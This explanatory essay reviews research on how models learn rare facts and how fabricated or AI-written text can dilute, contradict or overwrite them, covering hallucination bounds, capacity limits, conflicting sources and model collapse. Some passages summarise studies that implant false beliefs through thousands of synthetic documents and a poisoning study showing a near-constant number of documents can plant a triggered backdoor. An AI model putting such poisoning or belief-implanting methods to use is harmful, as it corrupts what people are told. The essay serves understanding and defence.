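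This is good evidence that AI had not yet overrun English Wikipedia, at least in the eight broad fields the researchers examined, such as biology, philosophy and sports. We can infer very little from it about Inuktitut. English Wikipedia has a huge amount of older text and many editors who can recognise bad writing, and the Greenlandic edition had neither. The method detects changes in style, so it would not have found Zhemao's articles.

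A chatbot can answer less accurately when the text it looks up has been rewritten by AI, even lightly. Huang and colleagues asked models more than 1,800 questions about news articles, giving them either the originals or AI-revised versions. Revision by GPT-4o-mini made little difference, but Gemini 1.5 Flash's versions led to clearly fewer correct answers. One article reported that France's president had questioned how Ukraine was supposed to protect the city of Kharkiv. The revised version merged his statement with a British one, and the model answered "the U.K." when asked which country's leader had raised the question. Versions by the newer Gemini 3 caused fewer such errors.

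Damage to a small language could also go unnoticed if the tests contain machine translations. Huang and colleagues took a standard test that compares a program's output with reference translations of sentences based on Wikipedia, and replaced those references with translations by GPT-4o-mini. Most programs then scored higher. In French, one program trailed another by 87.04 points to 88.39 on the original test but led it by 96.75 to 89.40 on the altered one. The experiment covered eleven widely used languages, for which human translators are easy to find. Test makers will be more tempted to use machine translation for a language with 60,000 speakers.

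## How does a model learn a fact that few documents state?

A language model might learn little about peachicks even if every document about them were genuine. A fact usually has to appear many times in a training corpus before a model reliably gives it as an answer, and facts in rare domains are seldom repeated. Most of the research on this used true statements or harmless invented ones, so it shows how poorly models learn rare facts even before anyone adds fakes.

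### More documents, more correct answers

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents were relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. A document was relevant to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents were relevant, and more than 55% when around ten thousand were.

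The counts include many documents that don't state the fact. When the researchers read 300 of these documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful. Ten "relevant" documents may therefore include only three or four that state the fact.

People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about obscure subjects aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the original model had already done badly on them.

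Collecting more web pages would probably not help much. The researchers compared five training corpora and found that the same facts tended to be common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Giving models three paragraphs from Wikipedia with each question worked better, and the models improved most on the rarest facts.

### How far have larger models closed the gap?

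Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times as many as BLOOM has, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the number at more than a quintillion, which is millions of times as many as BLOOM has.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the beginning of an article and counted the fact that came next as stored if the model could supply it. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts.

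Rare facts were harder to recall even when the model had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. But when it answered ordinary questions immediately, it recalled only 63% of the stored rare facts, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Letting the model work through intermediate steps before answering narrowed the gap from 21 percentage points to 12.5.

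Results are worse for facts outside an encyclopedia. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, but newer models did not do significantly better than older ones of the same size. When a computer scientist's work had only 10 to 50 citations, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the scientist's field and one verifiable detail, such as a paper or system. Li had dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which probably makes the relation between size and accuracy look tidier than it is.

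The two studies are compatible, because even an unpopular Wikipedia article is a good source that other websites copy and developers tend to include in training data. Facts about a little-cited researcher are more like those in a rare field. *PretrainRL* also found that several commercial models still did poorly on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects.

Common knowledge can also suppress a model's recall of related but rarer facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) describes earlier research on this effect, called "knowledge overshadowing". Facts about peachicks could be an example, since a model will have been trained on far more text about the blue adults.

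### Why a model may have to invent

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that some language models have to produce falsehoods even when trained on a corpus without errors. Their argument applies to *arbitrary* facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, such as a stranger's birthday.

It also applies only to *calibrated* models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability occur, on average, about that often in natural text. If a calibrated model produces each of 100 statements with a probability of 0.1%, these statements should together make up about 10% of natural text, though any one of them may make up more or less than 0.1%.

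Suppose ten documents each state how many men defended a medieval castle. Four are about the same castle, three are about another, and the other three are each about a castle that no other document mentions. Three of the ten documents thus state a fact that appears exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a classic statistical result, uses this share as the probability that the next document will state a new fact. About three of the next ten documents should therefore be about castles missing from the first ten.

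A calibrated model has to allow for castles missing from the corpus, so about 30% of the statements it generates will be ones it has never seen. Nearly all of these will be false, because each true garrison size has hundreds of plausible false alternatives and nothing in the corpus distinguishes them.

With a probability of at least 99%, the share of invented statements is at least

*s* − *m* − 300 × *T*/*F* − 7/√*n*,

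where *s* is the share of facts that appear exactly once, *m* measures how far the model is from being calibrated, *T* and *F* are the numbers of possible true and false statements, and *n* is the number of documents. For ten documents the last term is 2.2, so the formula guarantees nothing. For a million documents in the same proportions, a perfectly calibrated model and a million false statements for every true one, it gives

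0.3 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007 ≈ 0.29.

At least 29% of the model's statements about garrisons would be invented. If *m* were 0.1, the minimum would fall to 19%.

The model could remember every castle that appears once and still invent garrisons for others, because the number of facts that appear once only indicates how many are missing from the training data. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong when they appear several times, though they mention limited capacity as another possible cause of errors.

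The proof assumes that each document states at most one fact, that all the documents are true and come independently from the same source, and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, the least realistic condition for many subjects. A model that has learned about the chicks of related birds could reasonably guess that peachicks are brown, but it has no similar basis for guessing about a castle's garrison. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* and tested models on new materials and DNA sequences. Models whose training data contained more facts that appeared only once made more correct discoveries, so the same tendency to go beyond the corpus can also produce true statements.

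Kalai and Vempala's original result applies to text that a model generates without being asked a question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, because correcting probabilities that are systematically too high or too low lowers a model's average penalty.

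Later training can change this, so the bound does not directly apply to a finished chatbot. A model need not invent anything if it answers only from what it has stored and otherwise outputs "I don't know." *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that deliberately making a model overconfident about well-learned facts reduced its inventions. In the same experiments, the exact effect of facts that appear once varied considerably between models and datasets, so the bound is more useful for explaining why models invent facts than for predicting how a particular chatbot will behave.

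### How much a model can store

A model can also fail to learn facts that are in its corpus, because its parameters can store only a limited amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this limit with invented biographies, each of which gave a person's birth date, university, employer and a few other details. Because they had chosen the details at random, they could calculate how many bits of information a model had stored. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

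Models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about one when it appeared 100 times. At two bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) confirms that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

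The researchers then filled seven-eighths of the training text with "junk" biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The junk didn't contradict the useful facts, since it was about different people, and every useful fact still appeared 100 times. Even so, the model stored up to 20 times less useful information than it did without the junk.

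Repeating the useful facts more often reduced the damage. With 1,000 encounters per useful fact, the model stored only 1.3 times less than it had with 100 encounters and no junk. When the junk was the same 1,000 biographies repeated, the model lost nothing, so text full of details that never recur seems to do much more harm than repetitive text.

This is an early result from small models, and a corpus with 100 million random biographies is an extreme case. Ordinary web text has grammar, common knowledge and other patterns that are useful to learn.

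### A threshold for learning facts

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and used the mixture to train Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The wording and order of the sentences changed each time a biography appeared. To test a model, they gave it the beginning of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it continued with exactly the right city.

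The *mixing ratio* is the share of the training text made up of biographies. In the main experiments, each model trained on 32 billion tokens and learned almost none of the facts if the ratio was below a critical value.

| Parameters | Biographies | Mixing ratio | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 320,000 | 10% to 25% | Close to 0% |
| 70 million | 320,000 | Above 30%, up to 45% | Rising steadily |
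| 410 million | 1.28 million | 10% to 30% | Close to 0% |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 40% | 80% |

Models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters showed a similar jump. The researchers also fixed the ratio at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% and varied model size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size and then quickly rose above 60%. At higher ratios, smaller models could learn the biographies.

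Much longer training did not help below the critical ratio. At a ratio of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, showing it each biography about 3,000 times, and it still learned almost nothing. A fact's share of the corpus therefore mattered more than how many times the model was trained on it. At high ratios, halving the ratio roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy, but at lower ratios the training needed grew exponentially or faster as the ratio fell.

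At a mixing ratio of 30%, each person's biography made up only about a millionth of the text, because 320,000 people shared that 30%. Ratios of 20% or 30% are still much larger than Wikipedia's share of a real corpus, which may be less than 0.1%.

### Where the capacity goes

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing training to packing a bag of limited size. A fully trained model uses each bit of capacity where it lowers the average penalty most. If a fact makes up a share *p* of the corpus, storing one bit of it lowers the average penalty by *p*. The model could instead use that bit for patterns in the web text.

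The penalty on web text falls as models grow, but more and more slowly. A common approximation is

*C* + *A*/*M*<sup>α</sup>,

where *M* is the model's capacity and *C*, *A* and α are constants. The benefit of one more bit is the slope of this curve, α*A*/*M*<sup>α+1</sup>. A fact is worth storing only if *p* is larger than this benefit, multiplied by the share of web text in the mixture. The threshold for a single fact is therefore roughly proportional to

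1/*M*<sup>α+1</sup>.

A small model still has many useful patterns to learn from web text, so it has no capacity left for rare facts. A large model has already learned those patterns, so rare facts become the best use of its remaining capacity. For a collection of *S* equally common facts, the critical mixing ratio is roughly proportional to *S*/*M*<sup>α+1</sup>, so a collection with twice as many facts needs twice the ratio. Gu and colleagues based two remedies on this formula, and both make each remaining fact more frequent.

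Researchers tested the power law by dividing 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared with different frequencies. The measured exponent was 1.15, close to the 1.28 that the theory predicted from how fast the penalty on web text fell. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare.

They also found a rough power law in three families of publicly available models, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. The larger the model, the less popular a subject could be before accuracy on PopQA fell below 60%. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because they had to estimate a subject's frequency in the training data from visits to its Wikipedia page.

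The jump was sharp because all the biographies in the main experiments were equally common and equally hard to learn, so they became worth storing at almost the same point. Real facts vary in frequency and difficulty, so they would cross their thresholds at different points. This may be why Kandpal and colleagues saw accuracy rise gradually with the number of documents.

### What added text could do to a rare domain

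These experiments suggest that new text can push genuine facts below the threshold without contradicting them, though nobody appears to have tested this with AI-written text and a real rare subject.

Suppose 50 documents in a corpus of a billion state a fact about a rare disease, and a particular model needs 40 per billion to learn it. If developers add 300 million AI-written documents on other subjects, the frequency falls to 38 per billion. The model no longer learns the fact, even though all 50 genuine documents are still there and every added document may be accurate.

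A larger model could offset the added pages. By the measured power law, it would need to be about 26% larger, which would lower the threshold by a factor of 1.3. Dilution is therefore a bigger concern for small models, such as those that run on a phone, than for the largest ones.

This kind of damage depends on the total amount of competing text in the corpus and how much of it is worth learning, not on the local share of fakes. Three hundred fabricated reports about one disease take up almost none of a large model's capacity, even if they outnumber the genuine ones. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites resemble one another more than other sites do, so AI text might compete less for capacity than the same amount of human writing. Pages full of invented names, dates and figures would be closer to Allen-Zhu and Li's random biographies, which did the most harm.

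A model is also more likely to learn a false claim about the subject itself if the fakes agree with each other. If 300 captions describe a baby peacock as blue and four describe it as brown, the false description is 75 times as frequent. A model that needs more than four examples but fewer than 300 to learn a fact may learn that the chicks are blue without ever learning that they are brown.

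## Which version does a model follow when sources disagree?

A model large enough to learn from four captions may learn both that peachicks are brown and that they are blue. Its answer then depends partly on how many documents support each colour. In experiments, the answer also depended heavily on whether the false documents agreed with each other.

### Right and wrong solutions in one corpus

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on corpora of 5,000 mathematics problems each, covering arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Every problem appeared once with a right solution and once with a wrong one.

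In one corpus, the errors were random. The correct answer to 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* is 2*x* + 15, but a wrong solution might give 2*x* + 11. In another corpus, the errors were coherent, because all wrong solutions to one type of problem followed the same false rule. For example, a rule that multiplies only the first term in the brackets turns 3(2*x* + 5) into 6*x* + 5, so the final answer to the same problem is always 2*x* + 5.

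Testing whether a model gives the right solution a higher probability than a wrong one is misleading when errors are random. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong solutions, and a model gives 50% to the right solution and 5% to each wrong one. The right solution is ten times as likely as any wrong one, but the model will still be wrong half the time if its answers are sampled from these probabilities.

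Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced, and calculated

share = *P*(right) / (*P*(right) + *P*(wrong₁) + *P*(wrong₂) + …).

In the example, the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in Krestnikov's corpus would also score 50%, because the corpus had one right and one wrong solution for each problem and no other errors. A score above 50% means the model favoured the right solution more than its frequency would explain.

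The largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0% against random errors, while the simple comparison would have suggested 87.4%. Against coherent errors the same model scored 48.8%, so it had no preference for the truth. The score fell slightly below 50% mostly because the false rule produced slightly shorter solutions, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. On problems whose solutions had equal length, the model scored 49.3%.

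Smaller models did not favour the right solution even against random errors, partly because they assigned probability to errors that never occurred in the corpus. In a second corpus, where each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, the preference for right solutions already appeared at 12 million parameters and was almost the same at 86 million (59.4%). Krestnikov also trained models with 418 million to three billion parameters. They scored between 54.5% and 56.8% against random errors and between 49.3% and 50.7% against coherent ones, so larger models were no better at favouring the right solution over a coherent false rule.

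It is not clear why random errors do worse. Krestnikov first suspected that a model favours whichever set of answers it can describe more briefly, but withdrew the claim after two experiments failed to confirm it. A third experiment suggests that predictability matters. It used the same possible errors, but a digit in each problem determined which one appeared, so a model could learn to predict it. The right solution's share fell to between 43% and 45%. The right solution was still more probable than the particular error in the corpus, so the models may have become less certain without switching to the false version.

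One exception was a coherent error in which a false rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. In that case, the right solution scored 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

### When errors are in the majority

Errors may outnumber the truth in a rare domain, and two of Krestnikov's experiments come close to this situation. In the first, the corpus contained several different random errors for each right solution. With two errors per right solution, a model that reproduced the frequencies would give the right solution 33.3% of the probability, and the 86-million-parameter model gave it 44.9%. With four, 80% of the documents were wrong and the expected share was 20%, but the model gave the right solution 36.1% and spread the rest over an average of eight possible errors.

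In the second experiment the errors were coherent, and Krestnikov varied how common they were. The model had only 3.5 million parameters.

| Share of wrong solutions in the corpus | Pairs in which the model favoured the wrong solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 90% |

An ideal learner would favour the false version in every pair once it was in the majority. This model did not always do so, but it favoured the false version almost three times out of four when that version had a 60% majority.

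The local fake share can therefore be a poor guide to a model's answer if the fakes contradict each other. Suppose four genuine documents state that 500 men defended a castle, and nine fabricated ones each give a different number. The local fake share is 9/13, or 69%, but 500 is still the most common figure. If *f*₁ is the number of documents that repeat the most common false version, an ideal learner that always gives its most probable answer will be right whenever

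*g* > *f*₁,

however large *f* is in total. This assumes that the genuine documents agree, which medieval chroniclers often did not.

### Facts that nobody can calculate

Models may be worse at following the correct version in most rare domains than they were in the experiments with sums. A model that has learned how to multiply out brackets from thousands of problems can apply the rule to a problem it has never seen, but it has no such rule for working out the colour of a peachick.

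Krestnikov's tests on Wikipedia are closer to this case. They used 20,000 English paragraphs, each paired with a false version with the names replaced. In the coherent version of the test, each name had the same replacement everywhere, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on an even mixture of true and false paragraphs, the models gave the true paragraph a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of 2,000 new pairs, no better than chance.

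When the replacements were random, the models favoured the true paragraph in about 70% of pairs. This result is nearly meaningless. A typical paragraph had eight names, each with many possible replacements, so a model with no preference for the truth would have favoured the true paragraph in almost every pair. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from the result.

The coherent replacements, however, created a whole false world in which nothing contradicted the claim that Tokyo was in Japan's place on the map. A fake peachick appears in a mostly true corpus, where facts about other young birds might count against it. Krestnikov found some evidence that such connections help. When problems with a coherent error also included a check based on another kind of problem, the models favoured the right solution in 60% to 71% of pairs. But this result comes from the simple comparison, which can exaggerate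 the preference, and a rare subject may have few connections to anything the model has learned well.

### Do AI fakes share their errors?

If AI fakes of a subject tend to share one error, they resemble the coherent case, in which the truth has no advantage beyond how often it appears. There are good reasons to infer that they do. Image generators learn from much of the same web, and people who want a cute baby peacock type similar prompts. The fake peachicks in Google's results looked much alike, and editing turned both photographs of epaulet orioles into pictures of red-winged blackbirds.

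Other details probably vary from one fake to the next. One generated image of a peachick may show three toes and another four, and a chatbot that invents the size of a garrison may give a new number each time. A model could learn the wrong colour from these fakes because they share it, without learning any particular number of toes. Human hoaxers might disagree more than AI tools do, unless they copy each other.

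Copying makes any error coherent. If a hundred websites repeat the same false garrison size, *f*₁ rises from 1 to 100, even though only one person or program made it up.

### What the model already knows

Krestnikov's models started with no knowledge. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested models that had already learned the truth. They continued training four versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on true and false statements of 52 facts. The false statements about a fact all gave the same wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

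When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more they gave it over 55% of the time. Usually, about a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version. False answers were less common than false statements in the new text, probably because the true version had appeared so often in the models' earlier training. A model's preference often changed abruptly after hardly moving for a long period.

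Churina and colleagues found that the specialised facts in their set changed less than concrete, common ones, although rare facts might be expected to be easier to overwrite because a model has fewer earlier examples of them. But the specialised facts came from general knowledge, chemistry, mathematics and translation, so the result is weak evidence about subjects with only a dozen documents.

What a model has already learned can also help screen out false claims, but only on subjects it has learned about. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on a stream of true and false claims. Their filter held back a claim if the original model assigned it a far lower probability than its own answer. When they paired a lie about a fact the model had already learned with a true claim about an invented person, the lie clashed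 more with the model's own answer in 78% to 83% of pairs.

The filter did little better than chance (53%) at telling a lie from a legitimate update to a known fact. It also depends on the model already knowing something about the subject. It would flag a claim that Paris is in Japan, but it would have no basis for flagging the claim about a silver mine in medieval Kashin if the model had no information about the town.

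### What makes a false claim stick?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught false claims to models that had already been trained, in most tests a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. For each claim, another language model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles and academic papers, that fitted a detailed story in which the claim was true. The researchers then trained the model further on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

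The models repeated the claims and generally applied them in practical tasks, such as writing recipes or software for a smart oven. They also mostly kept to the claims when the researchers told them that their training had included something false and asked what they "actually" believed.

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of the documents mattered by starting with a poor set and having an AI model correct one weakness at a time. The original documents contradicted the story in places, referred to it vaguely and contained leftovers such as "[Name Here]". The false claim took hold much better when the documents agreed with the story and stated it directly. Making them more realistic helped far less.

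The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made no difference. The models adopted the claim equally well when the researchers replaced them all with famous ones, replaced them with believable fictional ones, or removed them. Replacing technical terms with everyday language made the models adopt the claim less well in some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

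Consistency probably mattered more because training adjusts a model to predict the next words in its documents. If every document continues "bake the cake at" with "450 °F", the model predicts better by learning that number, whoever supposedly wrote the document. Using the source would improve its predictions only if different sources gave different temperatures. All the new documents supported the same story, so the experiment did not test whether a model would follow four credible genuine records over three hundred careless fakes.

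There is some evidence that writing style affects which source a model follows when documents conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) cites an earlier study in which language models favoured formal, well-written text with few spelling errors. This preference would offer little protection against AI fakes, which are usually formal and well spelled, and could put a breeder's hasty forum post at a disadvantage.

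Models applied false claims to related subjects more often when the documents making those claims were more varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. The added variety hardly affected the models' answers to direct questions about the claim. Hundreds of near-copies might therefore be enough to change a model's answer about the colour of a peachick, but varied articles about blue peachicks, their habits and their care would be more likely to affect its answers about peafowl in general.

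It usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents about a claim for the model to treat it as true. That is far more than most rare subjects have, but the number does not apply to pretraining, because half of the documents in this training concerned a single claim and in pretraining they would be a tiny part of the corpus. The model had also already learned the truth about most of these subjects. For the more plausible claims, fewer documents worked as well if each was repeated more often in training.

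Implausible claims were harder to teach. A model trained on documents about a false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. The more probable a false claim was under the original model, the more firmly training instilled it. That initial probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation on most measures. The claim that peachicks are blue is probably easy to teach, because the many descriptions of blue adults in a model's training data make it plausible.

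### Two answers in one model

A model that answers with one version of a fact may still have the other stored. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou looked for this in four models with one to four billion parameters. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people, added a second biography for 1,000 of them that named a different university or employer, and trained the models further on all of these texts.

The researchers then tracked how a prediction developed inside each model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a technique called the logit lens translates the state after each layer into a provisional next word. The researchers compared a model trained on both versions of the biographies with a copy trained on only one. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both models' predictions became steadily more certain until the last eight layers. In those layers, the copy's predictions became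 even more certain, while the predictions of the model trained on both versions became uncertain again. The other three models showed the same pattern.

Pham and colleagues also changed the model's answer without retraining it. They identified about 30 attention heads, small components that carry information between words, that contributed most to the answer the model had not given. When they amplified the output of these heads, the model switched to that answer in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The model had therefore not overwritten the other version.

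They found no sign of a general mechanism for settling conflicts, though their search was fairly coarse. Their results suggest that separate circuits (groups of connected components) retrieve the two versions, and that the prompt determines which circuit produces the stronger signal. If so, the same model could give different answers to "What colour is a baby peacock?" and "Describe the down of a peafowl chick", because fakes and genuine records often use different names for the bird.

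With real people and events, the same intervention worked in only 48% to 78% of cases. Real names have usually appeared in many other training documents, which may make the two versions harder to separate. The researchers created the conflicts through extra training after pretraining, so conflicts that arise during pretraining may differ.

The result gives some hope for repairing a model, because the model may not need to learn the genuine version again. But if four documents were too few for a particular model to learn that version in the first place, it has no second answer to amplify.

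### Do fakes need a majority?

Fabricated documents can affect a model even when they are a tiny part of its corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that roughly the same number of poisoned documents could implant a backdoor in each, even though the largest corpus, at 260 billion tokens, was 43 times the size of the smallest.

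This seems to contradict the finding by Gu and colleagues that a fact's share of the corpus matters more than how often a model sees it. Model size may help reconcile the two results. Souly and colleagues trained larger models on more text, and larger models can learn rarer things. By the power law that Gu and colleagues measured, a model 22 times as large could learn facts about 34 times as rare, which is not far from 43. The comparison is rough because they measured that law using smaller models and ordinary facts.

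Unlike a disputed fact, a trigger appears in no genuine documents, so none show what should follow it. If *k* documents contain the trigger and all continue in the same way, that continuation's share is *k*/*k*, or 100%, however large the rest of the corpus is. With a disputed fact, genuine documents give the model examples of a different continuation, so the fabricated one has only the local fake share, meaning the proportion of documents on the topic that are fake. Bixonimania, the invented eye disease, is more like a trigger, while the colour of peachicks is a disputed fact.

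Genuine records can outnumber fabricated ones on a subject without contradicting a fabricated claim that could harm patients. For example, a rare disease may have forty genuine case reports that describe its symptoms but never mention a particular herbal treatment. Ten fabricated reports recommending that treatment would be only 20% of the documents on the disease, but 100% of those on the treatment.

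When sources disagree, a majority of fakes makes the false version the usual answer, but even a minority can cause some false answers. A model that picks its words at random according to their probabilities will sometimes give the less common version. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, a false share of 10% produced a few false answers.

### When search results disagree

A model that looks up documents faces the conflict between sources again each time it answers. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 openly available models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, choose between two contradictory sources. Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, place or product that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose one of the two answers. Because the subjects were invented, the model could not use what it had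 learned in training, and much the same is true of a very obscure real subject.

The researchers first measured the probability of each answer without naming any source. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how far the probabilities moved. The models generally favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

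These preferences would often help in medicine, where institutions publish most of the reliable information. They might be less useful for photographs of peachicks, because the genuine ones may come from a breeder with fifty followers and the fake ones from an account with half a million. An institutional source can also publish a false claim, as the medical journal *Cureus* did with bixonimania.

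Repeating a table was enough to reverse the models' usual order of preference. When the prompt contained a social media user's table twice and a government agency's table once, all 13 models favoured the social media version. The preference shifted by 30 percentage points on average, although the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. Two identical tables from different users shifted it by 34 points. But when a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's version. The models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of independent sources.

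For a rare subject, this could make the number of copies matter more than the number of distinct fakes. If a search returns one genuine page and three copies of the same false article, a model may treat the copies as three pieces of evidence. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing exact duplicates would solve the problem in this experiment. But real websites often reword what they copy, and the experiment did not test reworded copies.

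Telling the models to consider the credibility of the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original order of preference. Further training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3, a small Google model, to give the same probabilities whether a table appeared once or twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 78% to 79% in the two comparisons reported, including for types of source absent from the training examples. The training leaves the model's original preferences in place, whether or not they are sensible.

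When two sources contradict each other, a better answer might be that the evidence does not settle the question. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as a third option and named no sources, seven of the 13 models gave it a probability of less than 3%. Four others, including the largest Qwen and Llama models, gave it at least 29%.

The experiment is well controlled but artificial. The models chose between short tables without writing out any reasoning, and none searched the live web, where a program first selects which pages the model sees.

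### When search results contradict the model's memory

False documents can lead a model to answer incorrectly even when it otherwise answers the same question reliably. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading material to the prompt, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

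Facts were more stable when the model also answered related questions consistently. For each question, Xu and colleagues asked about connected people, events and consequences, and scored how consistently the model answered. They then increased the number of agents that gave a wrong answer to the original question. Accuracy fell from 90% to 80% for questions with high scores, and from 76% to 60% for questions with low scores. A model may have memorised the colour of peachicks from a few captions but answer inconsistently about how they grow or moult, which would put the fact in the less stable group. The researchers reduced this instability in newly taught, little-known facts by about 30% with training that varied the context around each fact.

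A model also needs to be able to accept corrections from the documents it is given. If it learned in training that peachicks are blue, a genuine poultry manual in the search results is its best chance of giving the right answer. Tests that only reward a model for resisting false documents could make it ignore such corrections, but rewarding it for following whatever it receives would make it easier to mislead.

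The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the choice between conflicting sources as its first open research question. It proposes asking a model the same question with a verified update, with a plausible false update and with insufficient evidence, and counting how often the model changes its answer when it should and when it shouldn't. Testers would vary a document's date and origin separately from how persuasively it is written. For peachicks, that would mean pairing a breeder's genuine but clumsily written page with a polished false article, then swapping their writing styles.

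## Does repeated training on generated data erase rare cases?

Much of what AI models write ends up on the web, where later models learn from it. Rare cases can disappear in this process even if everything the models write is true, because a limited amount of text may leave them out by chance.

### How chance removes a rare case

Suppose one in every 1,000 chest X-ray reports mentions a certain rare finding, and a model reproduces this frequency exactly. Someone uses the model to generate 1,000 new reports. Each report has a probability of 0.999 of not mentioning the finding, so the probability that none of them mentions it is

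0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 37%.

A case that appears in generated reports with frequency *p* is missing from a sample of *n* reports with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If it is missing, a second model trained only on that sample can't learn it, and neither can a third model trained only on the second model's reports.

A finding that survives the first round can still disappear later. If it appears in one of the 1,000 reports, it has a 37% risk of disappearing in the next round, and if it appears in three, the risk is 5%. The table shows the probability that a finding has disappeared if every model reproduces the frequencies it was given and generates 1,000 reports to train the next one.

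| Original frequency | After 1 round | After 2 | After 4 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 53% | 69% | 84% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 4% | 15% | 42% |
| 10 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

An average would hide this loss. If 100 different findings each start at one in 1,000, about 84 will be gone after ten rounds, but the other 16 will each be about six times as common, so the findings as a group will be as common as before. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should study a single series of models, since developers can't afford to train many and average the results.

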